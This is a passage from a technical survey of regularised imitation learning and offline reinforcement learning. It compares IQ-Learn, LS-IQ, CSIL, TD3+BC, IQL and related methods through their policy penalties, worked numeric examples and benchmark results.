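The learner acts as randomly as it can while keeping its occupancy of every state-action pair within λ of the recorded one. The rewards are the Lagrange multipliers for these limits, so a pair's reward can be nonzero only if its mismatch is exactly λ. The reward is positive if the learner would otherwise visit the pair too rarely and negative if it would visit too often.

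Suppose a driver at a three-way fork is recorded taking the roads 60%, 22% and 18% of the time. Matching these shares exactly requires at least two nonzero rewards. With λ = 0.05, each share may differ from the recorded one by up to 5 percentage points, and the most random policy within those limits takes the roads 55%, 22.5% and 22.5% of the time. Only the limit on the most popular road binds, so that road has a reward of log(0.55/0.225) = 0.89 and the other two have rewards of zero. The difference between 22% and 18% disappears. This is reasonable if the data consist of about 100 independent choices, because the standard errors are then about 4 to 5 percentage points.

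Statisticians know this duality from maximum-entropy estimation, which finds the most random distribution that matches a set of observed averages. Dudík, Phillips and Schapire (2004), in *Performance Guarantees for Regularized Maximum Entropy Density Estimation*, relaxed the requirement to match them exactly and applied the method to the geographical distributions of species. *Privacy constraints in regularized convex optimization* (2009) writes out the two equivalent problems. In one, we maximise entropy while keeping each feature's average within Λⱼ of its observed value. In the other, we fit an exponential model by maximum likelihood with a penalty of Λⱼ times the absolute value of each weight. *Efficient Multiclass Implementations of L1-Regularized Maximum Entropy* uses the same pair of problems for classification. *Maximum Entropy Density Estimation with Generalized Regularization* (2007),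 also by Dudík and colleagues, covers convex penalties in general, including the absolute-value penalty.

In imitation learning, the learner can only produce occupancies that the transitions allow. At the traffic light, a false bonus of h for green lights lowers the loss by 0.2h, while the absolute-value penalty adds λh. The bonus is therefore exactly zero if λ is above 0.2, but if λ is below 0.2, no policy satisfies the limits and the bonus still grows without bound. The squared penalty always keeps the bonus finite but never reduces it quite to zero.

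A single λ for all pairs also works badly in large environments. Suppose the demonstrator divides its time equally among 10,000 pairs, so each has an occupancy of 0.0001, and λ is 0.001. The learner may then avoid all of them. If random behaviour never puts more than 0.001 on any pair, it satisfies every limit, and the learned reward is zero everywhere. Rare disasters can also go unpenalised. In the lane-and-ditch example, the learner can spend 5% of its time in the ditch when λ = 0.1.

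Weighting the penalty by the demonstrator's occupancy changes the limit to |ρ_E − ρ| ≤ λρ_E. The learner must then match each occupancy to within a fixed percentage and must never visit an unrecorded pair. Penalising the weights of a few features, as in maximum-entropy estimation, avoids both extremes if the features are good. RCAL's absolute-value penalty expresses a belief that rewards are sparse, but we can't interpret it as a tolerance for mismatched occupancies, because RCAL combines it with a margin loss instead of the min-max objective.

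### IQ-Learn's single objective

GAIL has to train a reward and a policy against each other. IQ-Learn, the method of Garg and colleagues, removes this contest by treating the Q-function as the only unknown. Every Q-function has one implied reward, r_Q, and the best policy for that reward is exp(Q − V). The expected reward of this policy plus its entropy is simply the soft value of the starting state, times 1 − γ because the occupancies sum to 1. With the squared penalty, the whole min-max problem reduces to

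max over Q: E_demo[ r_Q − c r_Q² ] − (1 − γ) E[ V(s₀) ]

For other penalties, a different concave function φ(r_Q) replaces r_Q − c r_Q². The V(s₀) term is the highest value any policy could achieve under the current reward, so subtracting it makes the objective compare the demonstrator with the learner. Without it, a Q-function could maximise the objective by giving every demonstrated pair a reward of 1/(2c), no matter how highly it valued other actions. SQIL drops this term, which is why its loss on demonstrations alone could be zero for a poor policy in the two-state loop.

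Garg and colleagues prove that the objective is concave in Q if φ never decreases. The squared penalty doesn't meet this condition, because r − cr² falls once r exceeds 1/(2c). In an appendix, they show that the best rewards for any policy never exceed 1/(2c), and that the saddle point is still unique. Where rewards do exceed 1/(2c), the objective can fail to be concave for the same reason that RCAL's fails to be convex. The concavity result also applies to a table of Q-values, whereas with a neural network the objective is generally not concave in the weights.

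### Regularised cloning as a special case

The introduction of the IQ-Learn paper claims that the method recovers regularised behaviour cloning. No appendix derives this, and the main text says only that the two objectives are similar. We can check the claim with the telescoping sum from the derivation of SQIL. For any valid occupancy, the average of V(s) − γV(s′) equals (1 − γ) E[V(s₀)]. If we use the demonstrator's occupancy to rewrite the V(s₀) term, the quantity to minimise becomes

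E_demo[ V(s) − Q(s,a) ] + c E_demo[ r_Q² ]

The first part is the cloning loss and the second is RBC's penalty. So the claim is correct for RBC on demonstrations alone, except that the two methods weight the steps of an episode differently and differ in whether they average over next states before squaring. The claim doesn't cover the penalty RBC applies to the learner's own transitions. Without a penalty, only the cloning loss remains, which agrees with the earlier result that cloning is a special case of min-max inverse reinforcement learning. Garg and colleagues also equate the expression with conservative Q-learning, a method for reinforcement learning from recorded data, when all rewards are zero.

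The different ways of writing V(s₀) have the same expected value but behave differently in training. Garg and colleagues found that estimating V(s₀) from starting states alone led to overfitting. They instead average V(s) − γV(s′) over both demonstrations and stored experience when the learner can interact with the environment, and over demonstrations alone when it can't.

### Faults in SQIL and ValueDICE

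Garg and colleagues explain their criticism of SQIL's convergence in an appendix. They argue that its reward depends on whether a sampled transition came from the expert or the policy, rather than on the ratio of the two occupancies, so the solution keeps shifting with the sampling. The appendix contains no proof, and the argument seems overstated. Averaged over samples, SQIL's reward is the effective reward from the previous section, ρ_E/(ρ_E + ρ), which depends only on that ratio. This reward changes as the policy changes, as GAIL's does.

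Garg and colleagues also criticise ValueDICE, a method by Kostrikov, Nachum and Tompson that minimises the KL divergence from the learner's occupancy to the demonstrator's. Its formula contains log E_demo[e^(−r)], and training on batches gives biased gradients because the logarithm of a small batch's average is not, on average, the logarithm of the true average. ValueDICE also updates the policy adversarially, which can move it away from the best policy for the current Q-function. Garg and colleagues remove the bias with an equivalent formula that has no logarithm outside the average. On Lunar Lander with one demonstration and ten seeds, however, the corrected version performed about the same as the original formula, so the bias did little harm there.

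### How well IQ-Learn imitates

On simulated robots with a single demonstration, IQ-Learn came close to the demonstrator's total reward on every task.

| Task | GAIL | ValueDICE | IQ-Learn | Demonstrator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper | 3,253 | 3,312 | 3,546 | 3,533 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,080 | 3,836 | 5,077 | 5,098 |
| Walker | 4,014 | 3,843 | 5,134 | 5,275 |
| Ant | 2,299 | 1,806 | 4,363 | 4,700 |
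| Humanoid | 233 | 645 | 5,227 | 5,313 |

The table's Humanoid result for GAIL may exaggerate the advantage of IQ-Learn's objective. Garg and colleagues' version of GAIL scored only 372 on that task, even with ten demonstrations, but Ho and Ermon's version matched the demonstrator. The two papers used different software and demonstrations, and possibly very different amounts of training.

The choice of divergence seems to matter less than the theory might suggest. On Lunar Lander with one demonstration, the χ², Jensen–Shannon and Hellinger divergences gave similar results over ten seeds, and only the KL divergence did worse. Training with the Wasserstein distance was hard on complex tasks. These tests all used IQ-Learn's training method, so they compare penalties more directly than comparing IQ-Learn with GAIL would.

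On Hopper, the episode totals of the reward that IQ-Learn recovered had a correlation of 0.99 with the true totals. This doesn't show that the rewards at each step match, because shaping terms largely cancel over an episode. Two reward functions can therefore give nearly the same totals while differing at every step.

### A penalty on both sides

For continuous control, Garg and colleagues' software departs from their derivation. It penalises the squared reward on the learner's transitions as well as the demonstrator's, because this made training more stable. LS-IQ, by Al-Hafez and colleagues, starts from this modified penalty:

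ψ(r) = αc E_demo[ r² ] + (1 − α)c E_π[ r² ]

Here α is the demonstrator's share of the mixture, usually one half. The best reward at α = ½ is

r = (ρ_E − ρ) / ( c(ρ_E + ρ) )

which always lies between −1/c and 1/c. In the lane-and-ditch example with c = 1, the rewards are 0.06 in the lane, −0.2 on the shoulder and −1 in the ditch. The conjugate is now a multiple of the χ² divergence between the demonstrator's occupancy and the mixture, and it can't exceed 1/c. For this learner it is 0.033, whereas the χ² divergence from the demonstrator alone was infinite. (The paper's main text gives the divergence itself an upper limit of ½, but its appendix implies a limit of 1.)

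Completing the square turns this objective into a Bellman-error problem, much as it did for SQIL. The demonstrator's part of the objective is r − αcr², and the learner's part is −r − (1 − α)cr². These equal, up to constants,

−αc ( r − 1/(2αc) )² and −(1 − α)c ( r + 1/(2(1 − α)c) )²

Since r is the implied reward, each bracket is a soft Bellman error with a fixed reward. The reward is 1/(2αc) on demonstrated transitions and −1/(2(1 − α)c) on the learner's own. With α = ½ and c = 1, the two rewards are 1 and −1.

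SQIL's rewards of 1 for the demonstrator and 0 for the learner don't fit this formula, because the linear term −E_π[r] makes the learner's target negative for any finite c and any α between 0 and 1. To get a target of exactly zero, the objective would have to penalise the size of the learner's rewards without comparing them with the demonstrator's.

In tasks that never end, the mismatch is less serious than it looks. Adding a constant k to every Q-value raises every implied reward by (1 − γ)k but leaves the policy unchanged, so only the difference between the two targets matters. SQIL's targets are therefore equivalent to ½ and −½, which LS-IQ uses at α = ½ and c = 2. The effective rewards are also equivalent, because SQIL's, ρ_E/(ρ_E + ρ), is always ½ higher than LS-IQ's best reward at these settings. In tasks that can end, adding a constant to the reward changes the incentive to end the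 episode, which is why LS-IQ gives absorbing states their own values.

This also helps explain how SQIL can work without V(s₀). Applying the telescoping sum to the mixture penalty gives the full RBC loss, including its penalty on the learner's transitions. For a fixed batch of the learner's transitions, that loss differs from the two-target Bellman error only by the cloning loss on the learner's actions. The gradient of this extra loss averages to zero if the actions come from the current policy, because a policy is already the best fit to its own actions. Fresh transitions with a lower target can therefore replace the V(s₀) term, though older transitions from a replay buffer do so only approximately.

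Part of the mixture penalty is an average over the learner's occupancy, so the penalty also affects which policy is best. IQ-Learn's software omits this effect. Al-Hafez and colleagues show that the policy should maximise r + (1 − α)cr² plus entropy, instead of r plus entropy. With α = ½ and c = 1, a pair that only the learner visits then counts as −0.5 instead of −1. They train an additional network to estimate this correction. Zhou and colleagues make the same correction in their method, which combines the mixture penalty with a KL penalty on the policy and has finite-sample guarantees.

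### What improved LS-IQ in practice

Al-Hafez and colleagues compared LS-IQ with SQIL, GAIL, a later variant of GAIL and two versions of IQ-Learn on six simulated robots. They implemented every method in the same software and used 1, 5, 10 or 25 demonstrations, with five seeds each. LS-IQ matched or beat the best of the others. But they tuned LS-IQ's penalty strength and entropy weight for each robot, while they took most of the baselines' settings from the original papers.

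In experiments that removed or added one component at a time, the additional networks for entropy and for the policy correction made little difference. Replacing the usual Bellman target for demonstrated transitions with the value of earning the maximum reward forever helped most. With a maximum reward of 1 and γ = 0.99, the target Q-value is 100 for every demonstrated state-action pair.

This target doesn't follow from the divergence, because if the learner matched the demonstrator exactly, the best reward would be zero everywhere and a Q-value of 100 would be far too high. Al-Hafez and colleagues acknowledge that using the target favours demonstrated actions and changes the original problem, and they leave open why it matters so much. It probably helps partly by fixing the overall level of the Q-values. The ordinary Bellman error on demonstrated transitions determines that level poorly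 in repetitive tasks such as walking, which may never reach an absorbing state.

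## Penalties on departures from the demonstrator's policy

GAIL, IQ-Learn and LS-IQ restrict the reward and derive the policy from it. A learner can instead restrict the policy, by penalising each departure from a reference policy π₀ cloned from the demonstrations. The reward can then come from any source, including a designer who knows the task. This allows the learner to outperform the demonstrator, though how much and in which states depends on the penalty.

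### The KL-regularised optimum

In a given state, the learner picks a distribution π over actions to maximise

Σₐ π(a) Q(a) − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here β is the weight of the penalty, so a large β makes the learner cautious. (In the introduction's KL formula, β multiplied Q and the weight was 1/β.) We set the derivative with respect to π(a) to zero and add a multiplier ν for the constraint that the probabilities sum to 1:

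Q(a) − β log( π(a)/π₀(a) ) − β − ν = 0

Solving for π(a) gives

π(a|s) = π₀(a|s) exp( Q(s,a)/β ) / Z(s), where Z(s) = Σₐ π₀(a|s) exp( Q(s,a)/β )

The maximum is β log Z(s), which replaces the soft value in the Bellman equation. The Q-values therefore include expected future penalties. *Reinforcement Learning With Sparse-Executing Actions via Sparsity Regularization* (2021) follows the same derivation with a reference that is the same in every state. Language-model training also uses this penalty, usually with a supervised model as the reference.

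The solution has the form of Bayes' rule, with the cloned policy as the prior, exp(Q/β) as the likelihood and Z as the normalising constant. Watson, Huang and Heess (2023), in *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning*, call such a policy a pseudo-posterior, because exp(Q/β) isn't the probability of any observed data. The Bayesian form is still useful for calculating the odds between two actions, which are their odds under the cloned policy multiplied by exp(ΔQ/β), where ΔQ is the difference between their Q-values.

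Suppose the reference policy is a cloned driver that carries on with probability 0.9 and brakes with probability 0.1, but the value of braking is higher by 1. With β = 1, the odds of braking rise from 1/9 to 2.718/9, so its probability rises from 0.1 to 0.232. With β = 10 the probability rises only to 0.109, and with β = 0.1 it reaches 0.9996. The policy approaches the reference as β grows, and as β shrinks to zero it picks the best action among those the reference sometimes takes.

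An action with zero reference probability keeps zero probability however high its Q-value, because a zero prior times any finite likelihood is zero. Equivalently, giving the action any probability would make the KL term in the objective infinite. A tiny reference probability has nearly the same effect. If the clone brakes one time in a million, braking needs a Q-value about 13.8β higher than the alternative's to become equally likely. This penalty is appropriate if the demonstrator avoided braking for a reason, but not if the demonstrator never needed to brake.

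A large β makes learning easier partly because it leaves less to learn. The error guarantee in *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) includes a factor that can grow exponentially with the horizon. Making β proportional to the square of the horizon controls this factor, but it also pulls the optimal policy towards the reference, which may then be accurate enough without any data. A guarantee by Zhou and colleagues needs a similar qualification. With K practice episodes, N demonstrations and fixed penalty weights, their error shrinks in proportion to 1/K + 1/N, but they measure it on the regularised objective, whose best policy is not an exact copy of the demonstrator.

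### Other penalties on the same choice

The chi-squared penalty charges for relative changes in probability:

(τ/2) Σₐ π₀(a) ( π(a)/π₀(a) − 1 )²

The same method as before gives

π(a) = π₀(a) max( 0, 1 + (Q(a) − ν)/τ )

where ν makes the probabilities sum to 1. If no action reaches zero, ν is the average Q-value under the reference. In the example this is 0.1, if carrying on has a Q-value of 0 and braking has 1. At τ = 1, the probability of braking becomes 0.1 × 1.9 = 0.19.

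The total variation penalty is λ times the amount of probability that moves between actions. Each unit of probability moved to braking raises the expected reward by 1 and the penalty by λ, so the optimal policy moves all the probability to braking if λ is below 1 and none if λ is above 1.

We can also reverse the KL divergence and use β KL(π₀ ‖ π) as the penalty. This is the cloning loss weighted by β, apart from a constant, so adding a cloning loss to a reinforcement learning objective imposes the same penalty. The solution is π(a) = β π₀(a)/(ν − Q(a)), which gives braking a probability of 0.316 at β = 1. *Mixing Regularization for Average-Reward Q-Learning and Q-Planning* (2026) treats the two KL penalties and the chi-squared penalty as α-divergences, with α equal to 1 and 0 for the KL penalties and 2 for the chi-squared penalty.

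The table gives the probability of braking under each penalty, starting from 0.1.

| Penalty | Weight 10 | Weight 1 | Weight 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KL from learner to reference | 0.109 | 0.232 | 0.9996 |
| Chi-squared | 0.109 | 0.19 | 1 |
| KL from reference to learner (cloning loss) | 0.110 | 0.316 | 0.911 |
| Total variation | 0.1 | Anything from 0.1 to 1 | 1 |

At a weight of 0.1, the cloning loss still leaves almost 9% of the probability on the worse action, because the loss grows without limit as the probability of a recorded action approaches zero. The other KL penalty leaves only 0.04% on that action.

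The penalties differ more when we look across many states. Suppose the reference policy is (0.9, 0.1) in every state, and the second action is better by 0.1 in a hundred states and by 1.5 in one other. With a KL penalty from learner to reference and a weight of 1, the learner moves about 0.009 of probability to the second action in each of the hundred states and 0.23 in the last one. With a chi-squared penalty of the same weight, it moves 0.009 and 0.135. With a total variation penalty, it moves nothing in the hundred states and 0.9 in the last one.

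The KL and chi-squared penalties are flat at the demonstrator's policy, so the learner makes small changes nearly everywhere. Total variation has a kink there and acts as a sparsity prior on departures, making them rare but large. Squared and absolute-value penalties on a single number differ in the same way. Total variation therefore suits a demonstrator who is usually right and occasionally badly wrong, while the KL and chi-squared penalties suit one who is slightly wrong in many places.

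Total variation has two drawbacks. If λ = 1 and the estimated advantage of braking rises from 0.99 to 1.01, the policy switches from the reference to braking every time, so a small error in Q can change the policy completely. The penalty also doesn't exclude actions that the reference never takes, and neither does the cloning loss. If the reference always carries on and braking is better by 1, a cloning loss with β = 0.5 lets the learner brake half the time.

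### How some penalties remove actions

A policy that gives every action a nonzero probability can be dangerous if one of the actions is terrible. Li, Yang and Zhang (2019), in *A Regularized Approach to Sparse Optimal Policy in Reinforcement Learning*, work out which regularisers can remove actions. They add a bonus φ(π(a|s)) to the reward, with weight λ, so an action with probability x contributes xφ(x) to the expected bonus. If the slope of xφ(x) at x = 0 is infinite, giving an action a tiny probability always adds more bonus than it loses in reward, however bad the action. If the slope is finite, a bad enough action gets a probability of exactly zero.

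With the Shannon entropy used so far, φ(x) = −log x and the slope is infinite. *Sparse Markov Decision Processes with Causal Sparse Tsallis Entropy Regularization* (2017) instead used the Tsallis entropy, ½(1 − Σ π(a)²), which has a slope of ½. At weight 1, its optimal policy is

π(a) = max( 0, Q(a) − μ )

where μ again makes the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose a driver can take either of two good roads, with Q-values of 1 and 0.6, or drive the wrong way down a one-way street, with a Q-value of −1. The Tsallis policy takes the roads with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 and never goes the wrong way. With Shannon entropy the probabilities are 0.554, 0.371 and 0.075.

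The Tsallis entropy in this example has index 2. Only Tsallis entropies with an index above 1 can remove actions. The index-½ version used in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) never removes any. Li and colleagues also show that adding any amount of Shannon entropy to a bonus that removes actions stops the removal. Even a bonus that can remove actions makes the policy nearly uniform if its weight λ is large enough. Tsallis entropy distorts values less than Shannon entropy when there are many actions. In each Bellman update over k actions, the Shannon bonus can add up to λ log k to the ordinary maximum, while the index-2 Tsallis bonus adds less than λ/2.

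This Tsallis bonus is equivalent to a chi-squared penalty with a uniform reference, up to the choice of weight. With a cloned reference, the chi-squared penalty removes rare bad actions more readily than common ones. In the two-action example, where braking is better by 1, the learner stops choosing to carry on only when τ falls to 0.1. If braking were worse by 1, the learner would stop braking when τ fell to 0.9.

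### The rewards other regularisers imply

The introduction of an entropy bonus made log π a reward for which the policy π is optimal. Other regularisers imply other rewards. Jeon and colleagues found the general formula. For a strongly convex penalty Ω on the policy, with derivative Ω′(a) in the direction of action a, a demonstrator's policy π_E is optimal for

r(s,a) = Ω′(a) − Σ π_E(a′|s) Ω′(a′) + Ω(π_E), summing over all actions a′

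with Ω and Ω′ evaluated at π_E. Shannon entropy corresponds to Ω = Σ π log π, and the formula then reduces to log π_E(a|s). The index-2 Tsallis entropy gives

r(s,a) = π_E(a|s) − ½ Σ π_E(a′|s)² − ½

For the earlier driver who brakes at a junction 90% of the time, this reward is −0.01 for braking and −0.81 for carrying on, compared with −0.105 and −2.303 under Shannon entropy. If the driver always brakes, the reward for carrying on is −1 under the Tsallis formula and minus infinity under Shannon entropy. Any reward below −1 would also stop the Tsallis learner carrying on, so the demonstrations set only an upper limit on the reward for actions that the demonstrator never takes. Jeon and colleagues prove that shaped versions of their reward are also solutions, but not that they are the only ones.

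Maximising this reward minus Ω is equivalent to minimising only a penalty on departures from π_E. The penalty is a Bregman divergence, the amount by which Ω(π) exceeds its linear approximation around π_E. For Shannon entropy it is KL(π ‖ π_E), and for the Tsallis version it is half the sum of squared differences between the two policies' action probabilities. Unlike the cloning loss, the penalty is averaged over the states the learner visits.

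Jeon and colleagues learn the reward from samples by training a discriminator, much as GAIL does. In a choice among four actions, two of which the demonstrator never took, an ordinary reward network failed to learn the rewards of those two. Calculating the reward from a policy network solved the problem because the network's probabilities must sum to 1.

They then tested three Tsallis indices on four simulated robots, with 100 demonstrations and five runs each. The learner matched the demonstrator's score on every robot except Ant. The match to the demonstrator's action probabilities was usually closest with an index of 2 and loosest with an index of 1, which gives Shannon entropy. But when they trained new agents on the learned rewards, the match did not improve as it should have. The good imitation therefore came from the adversarial training and doesn't show that the final reward would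 work alone.

### Turning a cloned policy into a reward for more training

Watson and colleagues also work backwards from a policy to a reward. Their method, Coherent Soft Imitation Learning (CSIL), first clones a policy π_BC and then inverts the KL-regularised optimum:

Q(s,a) = α log( π_BC(a|s)/π₀(a|s) ) + V(s)

Coherent Soft Imitation Learning derives a reward from the behaviour-cloned policy π_BC by inverting the regularised policy update. The reward is α log(π_BC(a|s)/π₀(a|s)), where α is the temperature and π₀ is a uniform policy. It is called coherent because the cloned policy is already optimal for it. The inversion also produces terms in the value function V(s), but these only shape the reward and do not change the optimal policy. Because π₀ is uniform, the reward equals α log π_BC(a|s) plus a constant.

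The constant makes the reward zero in any state where the clone is equally likely to take each action. At the junction, with two actions and α = 1, the reward is 0.588 for braking and −1.609 for carrying on. A learner that acts like the demonstrator receives an average reward of 0.368 there.

If CSIL trained with temperature α and a uniform reference, every soft value would be zero, as with log π earlier, and further training would change nothing. CSIL therefore uses a temperature lower than α. If we halve the temperature and ignore later rewards, the soft value rises to 0.25 at the junction and stays at zero where the clone is uniform. Actions that lead back to familiar states now have an advantage, so transitions affect the policy.

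This works only if the clone is close to uniform in unfamiliar states. In the earlier example, a cloned network accelerates on ice with probability 0.99, so accelerating there would earn a reward of 0.683. Watson and colleagues found that ordinary networks for continuous actions often drift to extreme actions outside the data. They designed a final layer with periodic functions that approximates a stationary Gaussian process, a model whose predictions return to the prior away from the data.

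In practice, a uniform reference made policies diverge during further training, so CSIL uses the cloned policy as the reference at that stage. It also trains a separate network for Q and can use new experience to adjust the reward to correct errors in the final layer.

The cleanest comparison uses small environments with known transitions. Watson and colleagues trained all methods without wind, then tested them with and without wind as a random disturbance. The numbers are returns.

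| Environment | Cloning | GAIL | IQ-Learn | CSIL | Demonstrator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Several goals, starts anywhere | 0.200 | 0.253 | 0.244 | 0.257 | 0.266 |
| Same, with wind | 0.086 | 0.105 | 0.104 | 0.107 | 0.123 |
| One goal, one start | 1.237 | 1.237 | 1.237 | 1.237 | 1.237 |
| Same, with wind | 0.002 | 0.043 | 0.002 | 0.044 | 0.052 |

With one start and no wind, every method in the table copies the demonstrator perfectly. Wind pushes the agent into states that the demonstrations don't cover, and cloning and IQ-Learn then fail almost completely. But CSIL's lead over other methods with rewards is small. A simple classifier-based reward also scored 0.044 in the last test, and maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning beat CSIL in the test with wind and several goals, scoring 0.111.

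On the standard simulated robots, CSIL came close to the best of IQ-Learn, SQIL and three other methods over ten seeds. Its advantage was clearer with a simulated robot hand, where adversarial training was unstable and CSIL matched or beat the behaviour-cloned policy it started from. These scores, like some of SQIL's, come from the best stretch of training. When the learner had recorded data instead of interacting with the environment, no method solved the tasks with few demonstrations.

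When CSIL learned from human demonstrations, the sign of its reward caused a problem. The rewards are mostly positive, which encourages the learner to keep an episode going, but tasks such as picking up an object should end as soon as possible. Subtracting the reward's upper limit fixed this. With up to 200 demonstrations, CSIL then solved lifting, placing and insertion tasks from state measurements, but only the simpler ones from camera images. CSIL can sometimes succeed from a single demonstration even when the clone fails, but if the clone still fails with many demonstrations, further training doesn't seem to help.

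### When the cloned reference is overconfident

A cloned policy used only as a reference has the same problem with unfamiliar states. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, studied Gaussian policies, where a network predicts a mean action μ₀ and a variance σ₀² for each state. Maximum likelihood training fits both in demonstrated states but doesn't constrain the variance elsewhere. They found that the variance away from the demonstrations fell towards zero during training, making the clone most certain in states where it had no data.

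The KL penalty becomes very large when the clone's standard deviation, σ₀, is small. If the learner's mean action is μ and the clone's is μ₀, the penalty includes the term (μ − μ₀)²/(2σ₀²). For a difference of 0.1 between the means, this term is 0.5 when σ₀ is 0.1 and 50 when σ₀ is 0.01. Its gradient with respect to μ rises from 10 to 1,000. The penalty therefore pushes the learner to copy the clone most strongly in the states where the clone's guesses are worst.

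Rudner and colleagues isolated the effect of the reference policy's variance by changing it while keeping the mean fixed at one that reached 60% of the best performance. Smaller variances produced larger penalties and gradients, and returns fell or stopped improving. The experiment stopped at a variance of 0.001 because smaller values caused numerical overflow.

Their remedy is to use a Gaussian process as the reference, with a variance that grows with distance from the demonstrations. The penalty is then strong near the data and weak elsewhere, so the learner can explore where there are no demonstrations. In a door-opening task with a simulated hand, the method reached 90% success within 100,000 steps, while AWAC, which constrains the policy implicitly, needed four times as many.

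An experiment on the same task shows that the reference policy's variance affects the result of training. All versions of the reference policy had the same mean, which succeeded about 80% of the time without further training. With the Gaussian process variance, the trained policy succeeded almost every time. With variances from neural networks, including ensembles, its success rate never exceeded 20% and later declined.

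These networks already had a minimum variance of about 0.01, so setting a minimum does not solve the problem. It limits the size of the penalty, but the penalty still pulls the learner towards a bad mean in unfamiliar states. Entropy bonuses and penalties on the network's weights did not prevent the collapse either. Laplace distributions, which have heavier tails than Gaussians, only made the problem less severe.

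The neural network references were competitive on an easier task, HalfCheetah with 15 demonstrations. The Gaussian process did equally well with one demonstration, so its advantage seems greatest when data are scarce. It also takes more computation, with each round of training on 15,000 recorded steps taking 47 seconds instead of 12.

### Offline reinforcement learning with a cloning term

In offline reinforcement learning, the learner has a fixed log of transitions with rewards and tries to improve on the policy that produced it. The main difficulty is that the learned Q-function can be badly wrong for actions outside the log. If every recorded steering angle is within 10 degrees of straight ahead, a network may still predict a high value for 60 degrees. A learner that maximises Q will favour such overestimated actions, and it collects no new experience to correct the error.

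*A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) added a cloning term to TD3, an existing algorithm that trains two Q-networks, uses the smaller of their two estimates in its training targets, and has another network that outputs a single action π(s). The resulting method, TD3+BC, maximises the average over recorded pairs of

λ Q(s, π(s)) − ( π(s) − a )²

This one change to the policy update was enough to match the best offline methods of the time.

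The results can be sensitive to settings, however. *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compared TD3+BC with its later development, ReBRAC, and with implicit Q-learning (IQL). On expert data for a simulated hammering task, a randomly chosen configuration of TD3+BC averaged 60, with a spread of 55, while IQL averaged 129, with a spread of 1. Keeping the best of five tested configurations gave expected scores of 119 for TD3+BC, 130 for IQL and 133 for ReBRAC. On human data, none of the three methods scored above 2.2.

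*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (2021) avoids the danger of evaluating actions outside the log. Its method, IQL, fits V(s) with a squared loss that weights underestimates more heavily than overestimates, so V approaches the best Q-value among the recorded actions. It then clones those actions, weighting each by exp(β(Q − V)).

Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Offline RL with No OOD Actions*, interpret this kind of method as solving an optimisation problem that penalises departures from μ, the policy that produced the log. They show that the optimal values can be learned without estimating μ, because every formula contains only averages over logged actions. In their account, the asymmetry of IQL's loss controls how strongly it regularises, which helps explain why a more extreme asymmetry can be worse in practice even though it should be better in theory.

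With a chi-squared penalty, their approach becomes Sparse Q-learning. It learns V and Q from the log and then clones each recorded action with weight

max( 0, 1 + (Q(s,a) − V(s))/(2α) )

where α is the strength of the penalty and 2α corresponds to the earlier τ. Actions with Q-values more than 2α below V drop out of the cloning loss altogether. The KL version, Exponential Q-learning, keeps them with small weights. In both cases the final step is ordinary behaviour cloning, and reinforcement learning only decides how much each example counts.

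Suppose 70% of the recorded actions in a state have a Q-value of 0 and the other 30% are mistakes with a Q-value of −3. With a weight of 1, the chi-squared penalty removes the mistakes, while the KL penalty reduces their probability to 2%. But if 99% of the actions have a Q-value of 0 and 1% have a Q-value of 4, KL raises the good action's probability to 36% and chi-squared to only 5%. At equal weights, the chi-squared penalty is better at discarding occasional mistakes than at picking out rare successes. Xu and colleagues found it more robust than IQL on noisy data, which is consistent with the first example. They also report strong results on maze and kitchen tasks, where the learner has to use values to improve on poor data.

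A cloning loss is infinite if the policy gives zero probability to an action in the log, so it is hard to use with a policy that can rule actions out. *Fat-to-Thin Policy Optimization* (Zhu, Wang and Nagai, 2025) uses two policies to avoid this. A heavy-tailed policy, which gives every action some probability, learns from the log. A second policy with limited support then learns from samples of its own actions, by reducing its KL divergence to the heavy-tailed policy. Neither KL divergence alone trained the limited policy well. In a simulated medical treatment task, the two-policy method scored highest and kept its doses within a narrow range. The reward in this task includes safety, so the result doesn't show what would happen if reward and safety conflicted.

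### When the cloning term holds the policy back

If the recorded actions are not the best ones, a cloning term keeps pulling the policy towards them even after the learner has found better ones. *Proximal Action Replacement for Behavior Cloning Actor-Critic in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves this for TD3+BC. At the best action, the gradient of Q is zero but the gradient of the cloning term is not, so training cannot converge there for any finite λ.

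The paper's test problem has two-dimensional actions, with the best action at (0, 0) and the recorded actions centred on (2, 2). Q is minus the squared distance from the best action. Given the correct Q, the optimum of the TD3+BC objective is (1, 1) at λ = 1 and (0.2, 0.2) at λ = 9. In the experiments, policies trained with squared-error, KL and likelihood versions of the cloning term never reached the best action, though the likelihood version came closest.

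Some policy penalties avoid this limit. In the two-action example, the learned policy matches the best policy exactly if the weight on a total variation or chi-squared penalty is low enough. In the test problem, though, even a penalty on the absolute distance would keep the policy short of the best action, because the Q-function is smooth and the gain from the last small step towards that action is close to zero.

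The constraint is still needed because the Q-function's training targets depend on the actions the policy would take next. *Proximal Action Replacement* shows that the lowest error the Q-function can reach grows with the squared distance between the learned policy and the one that produced the data. The method therefore keeps the cloning term but changes which actions the policy imitates. When a slowly updated copy of the policy outputs an action that lies more in the direction of increasing Q than the recorded one, the method clones that action instead. It gives less weight to replacement actions with unusual Q-values.

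The following normalised scores are for logs that mix expert and mediocre behaviour.

| Robot | TD3+BC | TD3+BC with replacement | IQL | IQL with replacement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HalfCheetah | 90.7 | 95.1 | 86.7 | 93.4 |
| Hopper | 98.0 | 111.6 | 91.5 | 108.5 |
| Walker2d | 110.1 | 111.7 | 109.6 | 111.0 |

The largest gains were on Hopper. Stronger methods benefited less, and some scores fell: one method dropped from 95.8 to 93.1 on HalfCheetah, and another from 112.5 to 111.5 on Walker2d.

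In other settings, the cloning term is important. *Intention-Conditioned Flow Occupancy Models* (2025) removed it from a method that pre-trains on unlabelled data and then fine-tunes for a task, and concluded from eight seeds on four tasks that the term is a key component.

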